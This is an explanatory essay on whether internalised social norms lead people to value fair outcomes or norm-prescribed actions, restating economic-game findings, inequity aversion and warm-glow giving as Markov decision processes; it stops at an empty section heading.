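# Do internalised norms make people value outcomes or actions? The two theories and their statement as Markov decision processes

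## What it means to internalise a norm, and how a Markov decision process describes it

A social norm is a rule that requires or forbids some behaviour, and that the members of a group know and informally enforce. Norms cover table manners, queues, dress, tipping, the sharing of food and the treatment of strangers, and people who break them can expect anger, gossip or exclusion. Yet people also follow norms when nobody can punish or reward them. The usual explanation is internalisation, in which a person comes to value what a norm prescribes for its own sake.

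Theorists who accept that explanation still disagree about what the person then values. On the outcome view, internalised norms attach reward to states of affairs, regardless of who or what brings them about. On the action view, they attach reward to the agent's own acts, regardless of what follows. Someone who has internalised a norm of sharing money equally would value an equal division on the first view and the act of dividing equally on the second. The two views often predict the same behaviour, and in ordinary prose a writer can switch between them without noticing. The psychologists Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, made this harder to do by restating the main explanations of norm-following in the language of reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn which choices bring reward. Their main tool is the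 Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice made of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function.

### Compliance without sanctions

The economist Robert Frank listed everyday cases in which people seem to act without a selfish motive, such as tipping at a roadside restaurant they will never visit again, not littering on a lonely beach, and returning a lost wallet with the cash still in it. A sceptic can usually find a selfish motive (perhaps the tipper fears a scene). *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) retells Frank's cases but therefore puts more weight on laboratory games, where an experimenter can remove selfish motives.

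Two of these games come up throughout the literature. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) only proposes a division. If the second player (the responder) accepts it, both receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing as dictator and accepts any positive amount as responder. A proposer who expects such a responder offers the smallest sum the rules allow.

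Real players behave differently. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-study of more than a hundred experiments, found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing, and about 17 per cent split the sum equally. In ultimatum games the average offer is nearer 40 per cent, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen. Only the proposer in an ultimatum game has a selfish reason to be generous, because the responder may refuse. Responders turned down about 16 per cent of offers, and each refusal cost them money.

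The same pattern appears in games of cooperation. Sripada and Stich describe a public goods experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 money units per round. A player could keep a unit or invest it in a common project, which paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. Investing a unit therefore cost the investor a net 0.6 units, while the group as a whole gained. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units; if nobody invested, each kept 20; if three invested everything and one invested nothing, the free-rider ended with 44. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after each of the six rounds and kept identities hidden, so nobody could build a reputation. People still invested far more than purely self-interested players would. When the experimenters let players pay one unit to take three from someone else, 84.3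 per cent did so at least once, although they would not meet the person they punished again.

Honesty is another case. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experimental studies in which subjects could earn more by lying. Typically, a subject privately sees a random result, such as the roll of a die, and receives more money for reporting a higher one. Nobody can tell whether any single report is true, but researchers can compare a whole group's reports with what chance would produce. Across more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries, Abeler and colleagues found that people lie surprisingly little.

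None of these results shows by itself that people are following a norm. A dictator who gives away three dollars may just be kind. Morris and Cushman acknowledge that a proper test would vary whether the relevant norm is present, and that most experiments on economic games do not. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, avoid part of this problem by using an arbitrary rule. Their participants, alone and anonymous at a computer, moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line beyond a red traffic light. Each began with 20 money units and lost one per second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green and that moving as fast as possible earned the most. Waiting cost participants about half of their money and helped nobody, so kindness could not explain why someone would wait.

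Seventy per cent of participants waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 57.8 per cent waited. The rate was similar, at 59.7 per cent, when the experimenters replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross. Overall, participants gave up 48 per cent of their possible earnings. Gächter and colleagues put the comparable share at 28 per cent in dictator games and 75 per cent in honesty tasks.

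An experimenter's written instruction is a weak example of a norm because no group backs it, but people who judged the task from outside still treated it as one. Nearly 80 per cent rated waiting as very socially appropriate, and 90 per cent rated jumping the light as somewhat or very inappropriate. A more serious concern is that much of the waiting depended on other people. Gächter and colleagues asked a further set of participants what they would do under five different assumptions about how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. Nineteen per cent followed it in every case, 29 per cent never did, 30 per cent followed it only once disapproval passed some threshold, and the rest showed no consistent pattern. When the assumptions were about how many others obeyed the rule, 20 per cent followed it regardless, as did about 27 per cent in a later replication.

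So people commonly comply without sanctions, but only a fifth to a quarter may comply regardless of what others do and think, at least when the rule is pointless. Whether the remaining followers have internalised a norm depends on how "internalised" is defined.

### What earlier writers meant by internalisation

Sripada and Stich define a norm as a rule that specifies which actions are required, permissible or forbidden, independently of any legal or social institution. They claim that people comply with norms "as ultimate ends" and not as a means to something else, which they call intrinsic motivation. In their view, this independent source of motivation makes people comply substantially more than they would for instrumental reasons alone. People can still have instrumental reasons to comply, or fail to comply at all. For example, a person may tip both out of conviction and out of fear of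 the waiter, and someone who believes in tipping may still keep the money. Sripada and Stich trace the idea to the internalisation hypothesis in sociology, which goes back to Émile Durkheim. According to this hypothesis, once a group has taught its members a moral rule, they value compliance with it even where no outside sanction is possible.

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly distinguishes internalised norms from incentivised ones by what happens when the incentives change. Suppose a driver who loves speed keeps to a limit of 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she enters a stretch of road that she knows has no police, she accelerates, so for her the limit is an incentivised norm. If she had internalised it, the absence of police would make much less difference. Kelly also separates both cases from merely knowing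 a rule, as a historian may know the norms of ancient Sparta without feeling any pull to obey them.

Kelly collects several definitions from other fields, and they agree less than he suggests. The economist Herbert Gintis describes internalised norms as partly enforced by shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. That could fit a person who doesn't value equal sharing at all and shares only to avoid guilt. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson, who model how the capacity to internalise norms could have evolved, write that "acting according to a norm becomes an end in itself", which favours the action view. Joseph Henrich and Jean Ensminger describe a desire to adhere to norms "and to see them enforced", which covers other people's conduct as well as one's own.

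Sripada and Stich use the phrase "ultimate end" for both outcomes and actions. They cite Daniel Batson's experiments on helping, from which Batson concluded that people promote the welfare of others as an ultimate end. They also cite cooperation in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas (games in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does) as a sign that people comply with norms of fairness and reciprocity as an ultimate end. Both findings may well be right, but the first is about valuing an outcome, other people's welfare, and the second is about valuing an action, complying with a norm.

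Kelly suggests that a person has internalised a rule when a mental system dedicated to norms has stored it. On his account, the rule then triggers behaviour directly, bypassing practical reasoning, so the person has to restrain herself to avoid following it. This process need not involve valuing anything, if valuing means weighing one result or act against another. Distinguishing this possibility from valuing outcomes or valuing actions requires a model that separately represents what a person expects, what she values, what she has stored from experience and what she thinks of doing.

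### States, actions, transitions and rewards

A simplified ultimatum game shows the parts of a Markov decision process (MDP). A proposer has ten dollars and can make only two offers: five dollars each, or nine for herself and one for the responder.

The *states* are the situations that can arise. In the starting state, s₀, the proposer holds the money and has to choose. The three possible end states are (5, 5), (9, 1) and (0, 0), with the proposer's dollars first. The *actions* available in s₀ are "offer five" and "offer one".

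The *transition function*, T(s, a, s'), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Suppose the proposer is certain that the responder will accept five dollars and thinks the chance of his accepting one dollar is a half. Then:

- T(s₀, offer five, (5, 5)) = 1
- T(s₀, offer one, (9, 1)) = 0.5
- T(s₀, offer one, (0, 0)) = 0.5

The *reward function*, R(s, a, s'), measures how good or bad in itself it is for the agent to take action a in state s and arrive in s'. For a proposer who cares only about her own money, R is the number of dollars she ends up with.

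From T and R one can compute the *action value*, Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. When the game ends after one choice, it is an average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') × R(s, a, s'), summed over all s'

Offering five dollars has a Q of 1 × 5 = 5, and offering one dollar has a Q of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy picks the action with the highest Q. This proposer therefore offers an equal split, despite having no regard for fairness.

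If further choices follow, Q has to include what they will bring:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') × [R(s, a, s') + γ × max Q(s', a')]

Here "max Q(s', a')" is the value of the best action available in the next state, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards may depend on the present state but not on how the agent got there. Where history matters, the modeller includes the relevant part of it in the state.

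The example becomes a dictator game if the second player can no longer refuse. Only one number in the model changes: the probability that keeping nine dollars succeeds becomes 1. Keeping nine dollars then has a value of 9, against 5 for the equal split, so a purely selfish player now keeps the nine dollars. If someone still divides the money equally, some part of the model must be different for that person.

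Morris and Cushman use the MDP to describe a mind, whereas many textbook MDPs describe a real environment in which an engineer has fixed the probabilities and the score. T is what the person believes will follow from her actions, whether or not she is right. R is how much the result or the act matters to her, so "reward" need not correspond to money. Kelly similarly observes that, strictly speaking, some state of her own, such as a fear of the ticket, motivates his speeding driver. Two dictators can therefore have different transition and reward functions even if they read the same instructions and decide in the same booth. If all the variables are in the person's mind, a norm can in principle alter any of them.

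### Four places where a norm can act

Morris and Cushman sort explanations of norm compliance by the variable that the norm changes.

In one group of explanations, a norm changes the consequences a person expects, which the transition function describes. She learns that others punish stinginess and reward fairness, and adjusts her forecasts. In the ultimatum example, a proposer who believes that the responder will accept one dollar with a probability of 0.8 values the low offer at 7.2 and makes it. If she then learns that the local norm is to split equally, and lowers the probability to 0.3, the same offer is worth 2.7 and she proposes five dollars each. She switches when the probability falls below five-ninths, where 9 times the probability equals 5. What she cares about stays the same throughout. Kelly's driver is another example of this kind of explanation.

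Norms may also leave a deposit in stored action values. There are two ways to arrive at Q(s, a). A person can work it out from T and R, as above, or she can keep a running average of how an action has turned out in the past and consult that, without considering what it will lead to now. Researchers call the stored average a model-free value, or a habit. After each choice the person moves her estimate part of the way towards the reward she has just received:

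new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. Someone who has spent years bargaining with people who can refuse may have stored a value near 5 for equal offers and 4.5 for greedy ones. If she carries those values into a dictator game, she splits the money equally, even though the other player can't refuse and she could keep nine dollars. She complies without sanctions even though she places no value on equality. How long such a habit lasts once the old rewards stop is an empirical question.

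The norm may instead change the reward function itself, so that the person values equal sharing apart from anything it brings her. In the dictator game she has to give up four dollars to share equally, so she will do it only if the added reward is worth more than four dollars to her. Of the four explanations, this one matches the definition of internalisation.

Finally, a norm may narrow the set of actions that a person considers. Nobody evaluates every option open to them, and a dictator who has internalised the norm may never think of keeping nine dollars. She then picks the best of the options she did think of, so the value of keeping nine dollars does not affect her choice.

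These explanations can all be true of one person, even of one decision. A diner may tip because the waiter would complain, because she always has, because she cares about it, and because leaving without tipping did not cross her mind. The explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, which weakens the argument from anonymous games to intrinsic motivation. Anonymity removes real consequences. If subjects believe they are anonymous, this rules out the explanation from expected consequences, but not the other three. Subjects may often not fully believe it. When Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran dictator games in which even the experimenter could not see who gave what, giving fell by about half. Some of the apparent generosity in an ordinary dictator game therefore seems to come from concern about being seen. The remaining gifts could come from habit, from a valued norm or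 from not considering the option of giving nothing.

Kelly's account, on which internalised norms bypass practical reasoning, fits best with stored habits or a narrowed set of options. Sripada and Stich write of ultimate ends, which fits a changed reward function better. Psychologists who study norms call both internalisation. Under the definition adopted at the start, a person who shares only from habit has not internalised the norm, however reliably she shares.

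### An equal division, or the act of dividing equally

If a norm has changed the reward function, people may have come to value either an equal division or the act of producing one. Morris and Cushman point out that theories of internalisation disagree about which. A verbal definition can leave this open, but anyone who writes down a reward function has to decide what the extra reward depends on.

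For the dictator with ten dollars, one version is a state-based reward, which depends only on the state reached:

R(s, a, s') = own dollars + 5 if s' is (5, 5)

The alternative attaches the extra reward to the action chosen, regardless of the state it leads to:

R(s, a, s') = own dollars + 5 if a is "divide equally"

Economists have theories of both kinds. In models of inequity aversion, people dislike unequal payoffs, which are features of the next state s', while in models of warm glow they enjoy giving, which is a feature of the action a. Under either function, dividing equally is worth 10 to the dictator and keeping nine dollars is worth 9, so she divides equally. We cannot tell from Engel's figures for average giving, however precise, which function she has.

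The two functions give different rewards when the outcome occurs without the act, or the act without the outcome. For example, if a machine splits the ten dollars evenly before the dictator acts, the state-based function gives her the extra 5, while the action-based function gives her nothing beyond her own five dollars. This holds as long as the states record only who has how much. If they also recorded who divided the money, the two functions would be harder to distinguish.

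A person could value both the equal division and the act of dividing. The function would then include a weight x on the equal division and a weight y on the act, and the ordinary dictator game would show only whether x and y together exceed four dollars. A theorist who holds that people value both still has to say how large each weight is.

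## The outcome view: norms teach people to value fair states of affairs

Economists developed the outcome view in most detail, although they were not trying to explain norms. Their results seemed to conflict, because people divided money fairly evenly in bargaining games but accepted very unequal divisions in experimental markets. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) explained both results by assuming that some people dislike inequity enough to give up money for a more equal outcome (inequity aversion). Morris and Cushman draw on this theory when they discuss how a norm could change what a person finds rewarding.

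### A dislike of unequal payoffs

For two players, with x for a person's own payoff and y for the other player's, Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Each "max" equals the gap between the players if that gap is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. α measures how much the person minds having less than the other (disadvantageous inequality), and β how much she minds having more (advantageous inequality). If β is 0.6, a division of nine dollars to one is worth 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2 to the richer player, less than the 5 she would get from an equal split.

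Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to shorten her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. To support the first assumption, they cite a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. For a given income of their own, people ranked equal outcomes well above those in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly. This is evidence for the outcome view because the subjects were ranking states, not choosing actions.

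The function gives a simple prediction for the dictator game. Suppose the dictator passes on a share s of the money, up to a half. She keeps 1 − s and leads by 1 − 2s, so:

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)s

This rises with s only if β is greater than 1/2. Each dollar she passes costs her one dollar but narrows the gap by two, so a person with β above 1/2 keeps passing money until the shares are equal. She stops there because another dollar would put her behind.

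A responder in the ultimatum game who receives an offer s below a half gets s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting it. If she refuses, both players have nothing, which is perfectly equal and worth 0. She therefore rejects any share below:

α / (1 + 2α)

When α is 1, the threshold is one third. If the total is ten dollars, she refuses an offer of three, which would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, and accepts an offer of four, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. An α of 0.5 gives a threshold of a quarter and an α of 4 gives four-ninths, but she never refuses half, however large α is.

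To fit the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. Even a proposer who doesn't care about equality should offer such people a third of the money. Nine in ten will accept, so he earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of the total on average. If he offers a quarter, only six in ten accept and he earns 0.45.

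The theory's best argument is that the same preferences lead to very different behaviour in a market. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere ran a game in which one proposer faced five responders, and a random draw picked the winner among those who accepted. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders had set their minimum acceptable share at zero. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder can make the payoffs equal by refusing. When her rivals will accept anything, refusing only takes her out of the draw, and the unequal division happens anyway. She then has no reason to refuse if she values equal outcomes, but as much reason as before if she values the act of refusing unfair offers. This favours the outcome view, but Fehr and Schmidt warn that it was a single study with few independent observations. The players may also have thought that ordinary fairness norms don't apply to a market.

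The theory fits the dictator game less well. In its linear form, it predicts that every dictator gives either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt put about 40 per cent of people above the β threshold of 1/2, so about 40 per cent of dictators should split equally and the rest should keep everything. Engel's meta-study found far fewer equal splits, and many dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute this prediction. To fix this, they let the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. For example, if a lead of g dollars costs the dictator 0.1 × g², she does best with a lead of $2.50 and passes $3.75 of her $10. This change allows the model to predict gifts between nothing and half, but if researchers can choose the shape of the curve after seeing the data, the theory is easier to fit and harder to refute.

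Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000. In their model, a person compares her payoff only with the group's average, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's she compares it with every other player's payoff. This difference matters little with two players but can matter a good deal with three. If three players hold 4, 0 and 8 dollars, the one with 4 has the average, so the inequality doesn't trouble her in Bolton and Ockenfels's model. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she loses 2β for being ahead of one player and 2α for being behind the other.

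### Equality as a reward, whoever brings it about

Fehr and Schmidt's U can serve as the reward function R(s, a, s') of a Markov decision process, with x and y as the payoffs in s'. The reward is state-based because U doesn't depend on the action a. Unlike the fixed bonus for an equal split in the earlier dictator example, it also rewards progress towards equality, so someone with a high enough β prefers (6, 4) to (9, 1).

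A person with this reward function doesn't care who equalises the money. Suppose a dictator knows that a computer will equalise any division she chooses. Keeping nine dollars and splitting the money evenly both end in (5, 5), so both have a Q of 5, and she has no reason to prefer the fair action.

She also adapts when circumstances change. Suppose the dictator knows that the second player already has four dollars. If her β is above 1/2, she passes three of her ten dollars, and each ends with seven. Someone who valued handing over half would pass five and leave the other player with nine. Because she judges actions by their outcomes, she can also judge ones she has never seen or tried. Even if she learned about fairness only by sharing sweets, she can decide whether to vote for a tax or pay to remove money from a richer player by working out the resulting division.

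This flexibility depends on how she chooses as well as on what she values. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) applies the distinction between calculated and habitual values to morality. A person who values equal outcomes but acts from habit could keep splitting evenly after even splits stopped producing equality. Rigid sharing is therefore weaker evidence against the outcome view than it looks. Flexible sharing is good evidence for the view only if an agent who valued the act would have behaved differently.

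In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller gave people a series of dictator games that varied how much the other player received for each dollar given up. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, tests whether a person's choices are consistent. If she picks division A when she could have afforded B, she should not pick B in another game where A would have cost less. Nearly all the subjects passed this test or came close, as if each had a stable preference over her own money and the other player's.

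Outcome-based preferences predict this. If each dollar passed becomes m dollars for the recipient, passing it narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, so an inequity-averse dictator gives when β is greater than 1/(1 + m). This threshold is 1/4 when gifts triple in value and 2/3 when they halve.

But a person who values an act can also respond to its price. Suppose a dictator has $10 and making the payoffs equal gives her a reward worth $6 to her. If gifts triple in value, she has to pass $2.50 to equalise, and at an even exchange she has to pass $5. She does so in both cases. If gifts shrink to a third, she would have to pass $7.50, so she keeps everything. Her choices are the same whether the reward comes from the equal state or from the act of equalising. The second player in these games starts with nothing, so he ends up with exactly what the dictator has given him, and any preference about what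 he has could equally be a preference about what she gives. Andreoni and Miller's result does count against a rule that people follow at any cost, but both views allow a reward that people trade against money.

### How people could learn to value equality

Fehr and Schmidt take the dislike of inequality as given, so it could be innate. A theory of internalised norms requires that people learn at least some of it. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) argue that experience must substantially shape how people weigh one person's interests against another's, because societies differ so much. Some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others regard it as a duty. This variation shows that people learn something about fairness, but they could be learning either which divisions are good or which acts are good.

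One possible mechanism is secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* uses it to explain how small children begin to comply with norms. In its example, a child comes to value giving after she gives away a toy and gets a hug, or watches another child do so. Here the child values an act, but to support the outcome view she would have to value the sight of equal shares. That could happen if adults were pleased whenever siblings had equal shares, whoever had arranged it. If adults mostly praise the child who shares, her own act predicts praise better than equal shares do, and the same mechanism would favour the action view.

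Brain research doesn't settle this either. In *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018) review evidence that complying with norms of fairness and cooperation engages brain regions that process reward, but both views predict that compliance is rewarding.

Norms may more specifically influence what people compare their payoffs with. Fehr and Schmidt say that people judge fairness against a neutral reference outcome, which comes from a complicated process of social comparison. They use an equal split as the reference in laboratory games because the players are strangers who receive their roles at random. The reference can be quite different elsewhere. They cite evidence that teachers' unions and school boards consider wages in other districts when they bargain. A society could therefore teach a person which outcomes are fair without changing her general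 dislike of unfair ones.

Some models of the ultimatum game describe this kind of learning step by step. Ahn, Haines and Zhang (2017), in *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, include two of them in their software for fitting models to people's choices. In both, the responder compares each offer with an internal norm, f, for what she should receive. In a model by Gu and colleagues, the value of accepting is:

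U = offer − α × max(f − offer, 0)

After each offer she adjusts the norm by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which has the same form as the rule for updating a habit:

new f = old f + ε × (offer − old f)

Here ε is the learning rate. In the other model, by Xiang and colleagues, the responder revises her beliefs about offers by the rules of probability (Bayesian updating). This model also includes a penalty for receiving more than the norm.

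In *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues (2024) fitted Gu's model to responders who each saw 45 proposed divisions of 20 euros. The 25 typical adults had an average α of 0.87 and ε of 0.23. Suppose a person with these values starts with a norm of 10 euros and receives an offer of 4. Accepting is worth 4 − 0.87 × 6 = −1.22, so she will probably refuse (the model allows for some randomness). Her norm then falls to 10 + 0.23 × (4 − 10) = 8.62. A second offer of 4 is worth −0.02, which leaves her almost indifferent, and her norm falls again to 7.56. A third offer of 4 is worth 0.91, so she will probably accept. The same state has gone from worse than nothing to acceptable because her norm fell, while her α stayed constant.

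This shows how experience could change the reward attached to an outcome. It is less clear that f is a norm. Ahn and colleagues also describe it as the offer that the responder expects, and a person can get used to bad offers without thinking them fair. With an ε of 0.23, the starting value keeps only about 7 per cent of its weight after ten offers (0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). A norm of equal sharing internalised over a lifetime would presumably fade more slowly, so the model seems better suited to expectations that adapt within a session. It also assumes that the person already minds offers below f, and so doesn't explain how she came to mind them.

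People can also adjust to a group without finding agreement rewarding. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* describes two experiments in which participants moved towards other people's economic choices. Winning money made the surrounding cues more attractive, but agreeing with the group did not, which suggests that the participants were copying. The researchers do not rule out a role for social reward, but a shift towards what others do does not by itself show that a norm has changed someone's reward function.

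### Paying to correct chance inequality

The best direct evidence that people value equality comes from an experiment in *Egalitarian motives in humans* (Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, 2007). In Fehr and Gächter's game, people who paid to punish free-riders could have been enforcing cooperation or reducing inequality, because free-riders also end up richer. The 2007 experiment separated these motives by removing the cooperation, so there was no bad behaviour to punish.

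In the experiment, 120 students at the University of California, Davis, played five rounds in anonymous groups of four, reshuffled so that nobody met the same person twice. In each round a computer gave every player a random income and showed everyone the four amounts. Players could then buy up to ten positive and ten negative tokens for each of the others. Each token cost the buyer one monetary unit and raised or lowered the recipient's income by three. Players could not profit from buying tokens, and there was no past conduct to reward or punish.

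Even so, 68 per cent of the students paid to reduce someone's income at least once, and 74 per cent paid to increase someone's. They sent 71 per cent of the negative tokens to people with above-average incomes and 62 per cent of the positive tokens to people with below-average incomes. Dawes and colleagues report that players at least ten units above the rest of their group received an average of 8.9 negative tokens and 4 positive ones, while those at least ten units below received 1.6 negative and 11.1 positive. The pattern did not fade over the five rounds, so confusion does not seem to explain it. Revenge does not seem to explain it either, because players who had lost money in one round did not send more negative tokens in the next.

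After the game, the researchers asked how the students would feel if they met someone who had received far more than they had. Seventy-five per cent said they would be at least somewhat annoyed, compared with 46 per cent when the gap was small. Those who reported annoyance or anger at the large gap had spent 26 per cent more on reducing high incomes and 70 per cent more on raising low ones. The 26 per cent difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test.

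Egalitarian motives can't explain everything the students did. For example, students with below-average incomes sent negative tokens to others with below-average incomes 12.2 per cent of the time. Some may have been spiteful, or bought tokens because they had nothing else to do.

The results also don't match the theory they are supposed to support. Dawes and colleagues conclude that Fehr and Schmidt's model fits better than Bolton and Ockenfels's because it specifies whose incomes people will change. Yet the linear version of Fehr and Schmidt's model gives the poorest player no reason to buy a negative token. If she pays one unit to take three from the richest player, she closes that gap by two but falls one unit further behind each of the other two players. Her total disadvantage stays the same, and she is one unit poorer. In the experiment, the lowest earners spent 96 per cent more on negative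 tokens than the highest earners. They may have compared themselves mainly with the richest player, or disliked inequality anywhere in the group, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's players dislike only inequality between themselves and others. Either would still be a preference about outcomes, but not the one in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about norms because Dawes and colleagues did not vary whether a norm of equality was present, or study how the students had acquired their preferences. Their results fit an internalised norm, but they also fit an unlearned dislike of being worse off combined with sympathy for the poor.

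The experiment also doesn't fully separate outcomes from acts. It rules out a desire to punish people for failing to cooperate, since nobody had failed to. But the students changed the incomes themselves, and some may have valued the act of helping a poor player or lowering a rich one's income. If the outcome view is right, they should care just as much about the computer removing the inequality, but in this experiment the computer only created it.

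## The action view: norms teach people to value doing what is prescribed

In *Social Norms*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences*, the social theorist Jon Elster contrasts rational action with action guided by norms in a way that favours the action view. He describes rational action as concerned with outcomes, so a person who wants Y does X to get it. He claims that action guided by norms is not concerned with outcomes. The simplest norms have the form "Do X" or "Don't do X", with no goal attached.

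Other norms add a condition, such as "If others do Y, then do X". In one kind, the condition even includes a good result, as in "If it would be good if all did X, then do X". But a person who follows this norm does X whether or not the good result comes about. For example, she may carry her wrapper home from a park already covered in litter, where one more would make no visible difference.

Elster's claim is about what norms require, which may differ from what people value. Parents who tell a child to share equally prescribe an act, but the child may come to value the outcome, equal shares. The action view adds that people who internalise a norm come to value the act itself. In his theory of charity, the economist James Andreoni worked out what valuing an act would involve.

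### A taste for giving

People may give to charity for many reasons besides concern for those it helps. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a "warm glow". In his model, a donor keeps x dollars of her income and gives g. If everyone else gives E, the charity has a total of G = E + g. Her utility is:

U = u(x, G, g)

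Her gift counts twice, once as part of the charity's total and once on its own. Leaving out one term or the other gives the two extreme cases:

- Pure altruism: U = u(x, G). She cares how much the charity has, and her own dollar is worth no more to her than anyone else's.
- Pure warm glow: U = u(x, g). She cares how much she gives, and the charity's total doesn't matter to her.

Andreoni calls the mixture impure altruism. In a Markov decision process, a pure altruist's reward is state-based, because x and G describe the state she reaches, while the warm-glow term is action-based, because g is what she does.

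The same kind of reward can represent a norm of proposing equal splits in the ultimatum game:

R(s, a, s') = own dollars + b if a is "propose an equal split"

Here b is positive and the same for every next state s', including the one in which the responder refuses and both players get nothing. The probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so the action value Q includes all of b, however likely the responder is to refuse. If the reward depended on reaching (5, 5), Q would include only b times the probability of getting there.

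This can change what the proposer does. Suppose b is 5, and a faulty connection means that a proposal of five dollars each goes through only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise both players get nothing. Proposing an equal split is worth 0.4 × 5 + 5 = 7 with the action-based reward and 0.4 × (5 + 5) = 4 with the state-based reward. If the low offer is worth 4.5, as in the first ultimatum example, only a proposer with the action-based reward proposes an equal split.

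She still follows the norm less strictly than Elster's "Do X" suggests, because she would make the low offer if it earned her more than $5 extra on average.

Andreoni's model needs some additions to serve as a theory of norms. It takes the warm glow as given, so a theory of internalisation has to explain how people learn it. In his model, more giving also produces more warm glow, but a norm usually prescribes a particular act. Someone who has internalised a norm of giving a tenth of her income may get nothing extra from giving a fifth. Many norms are also prohibitions, which require a negative reward, such as a dislike of performing usually harmful acts even when they hurt nobody.

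### What happens when someone else pays

Economists usually test Andreoni's model by looking at how a donor responds when the government taxes her and gives the money to her charity. If the tax is t dollars and she reduces her own gift by t, she has as much left to spend as before and the charity has the same total. Unless she was giving less than t to begin with, a donor who cares only about x and G will do exactly this, because the combination she liked best is still available. Economists call this complete crowding out.

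A donor who values giving would lose some warm glow if she cut her gift by the full amount, so she cuts it by less. The charity then ends up with more than before. Andreoni concludes that crowding out will be incomplete if people care whether a gift is their own or comes from others or the government.

The prediction of complete crowding out holds for any preference over x and G, including inequity aversion. *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) tested it with two dictator games. The dictator and recipient began with $18 and $2 in the first game, and $15 and $5 in the second. An inequity-averse dictator with a β above 1/2 would pass $8 in the first game and $5 in the second, leaving both players with $10 each time. Gifts should therefore have been $3 lower in the second game. They were about $2.21 lower on average, so crowding out was 74 per cent.

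It is tempting to conclude that giving is about three-quarters altruism and one-quarter warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that this is a mistake. They use a specific version of Andreoni's function:

U = (1 − h − k) ln x + h ln G + k ln g

The weight h measures concern for the charity's total, and k measures concern for one's own gift. The logarithms make each additional dollar matter less than the one before.

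A donor has $46, and her charity has $4 from other sources. A tax of $6 leaves her with $40 and the charity with $10. A pure altruist with an h of 0.6 wants the charity to have 60 per cent of the combined $50, which is $30, so she gives $26 before the tax and $20 after it. A pure warm-glow donor with a k of 0.8 gives 80 per cent of her income, which is $36.80 before the tax and $32 after it. Her gift falls by $4.80 because she is poorer, so crowding out is 80 per cent of the tax even though she doesn't care about the charity's total.

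The table adds a donor with both motives, and repeats the tax for a charity that starts with $28.

| Donor | Gift before and after the tax, charity starts with $4 | Crowding out | Gift before and after the tax, charity starts with $28 | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist (h = 0.6, k = 0) | $26.00, $20.00 | 100% | $16.40, $10.40 | 100% |
| Both motives (h = 0.4, k = 0.2) | $26.58, $21.69 | 82% | $22.33, $18.39 | 66% |
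| Pure warm glow (h = 0, k = 0.8) | $36.80, $32.00 | 80% | $36.80, $32.00 | 80% |

When the charity starts with $4, the second and third donors respond almost identically to the tax. When it starts with $28, the second donor cares less about adding another dollar to its total, so more of her reason for giving comes from the gift itself. The tax then crowds out less of her giving, while the other two donors respond as before. Researchers therefore have to measure crowding out at more than one starting level to tell the motives apart.

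### Books for children after a fire

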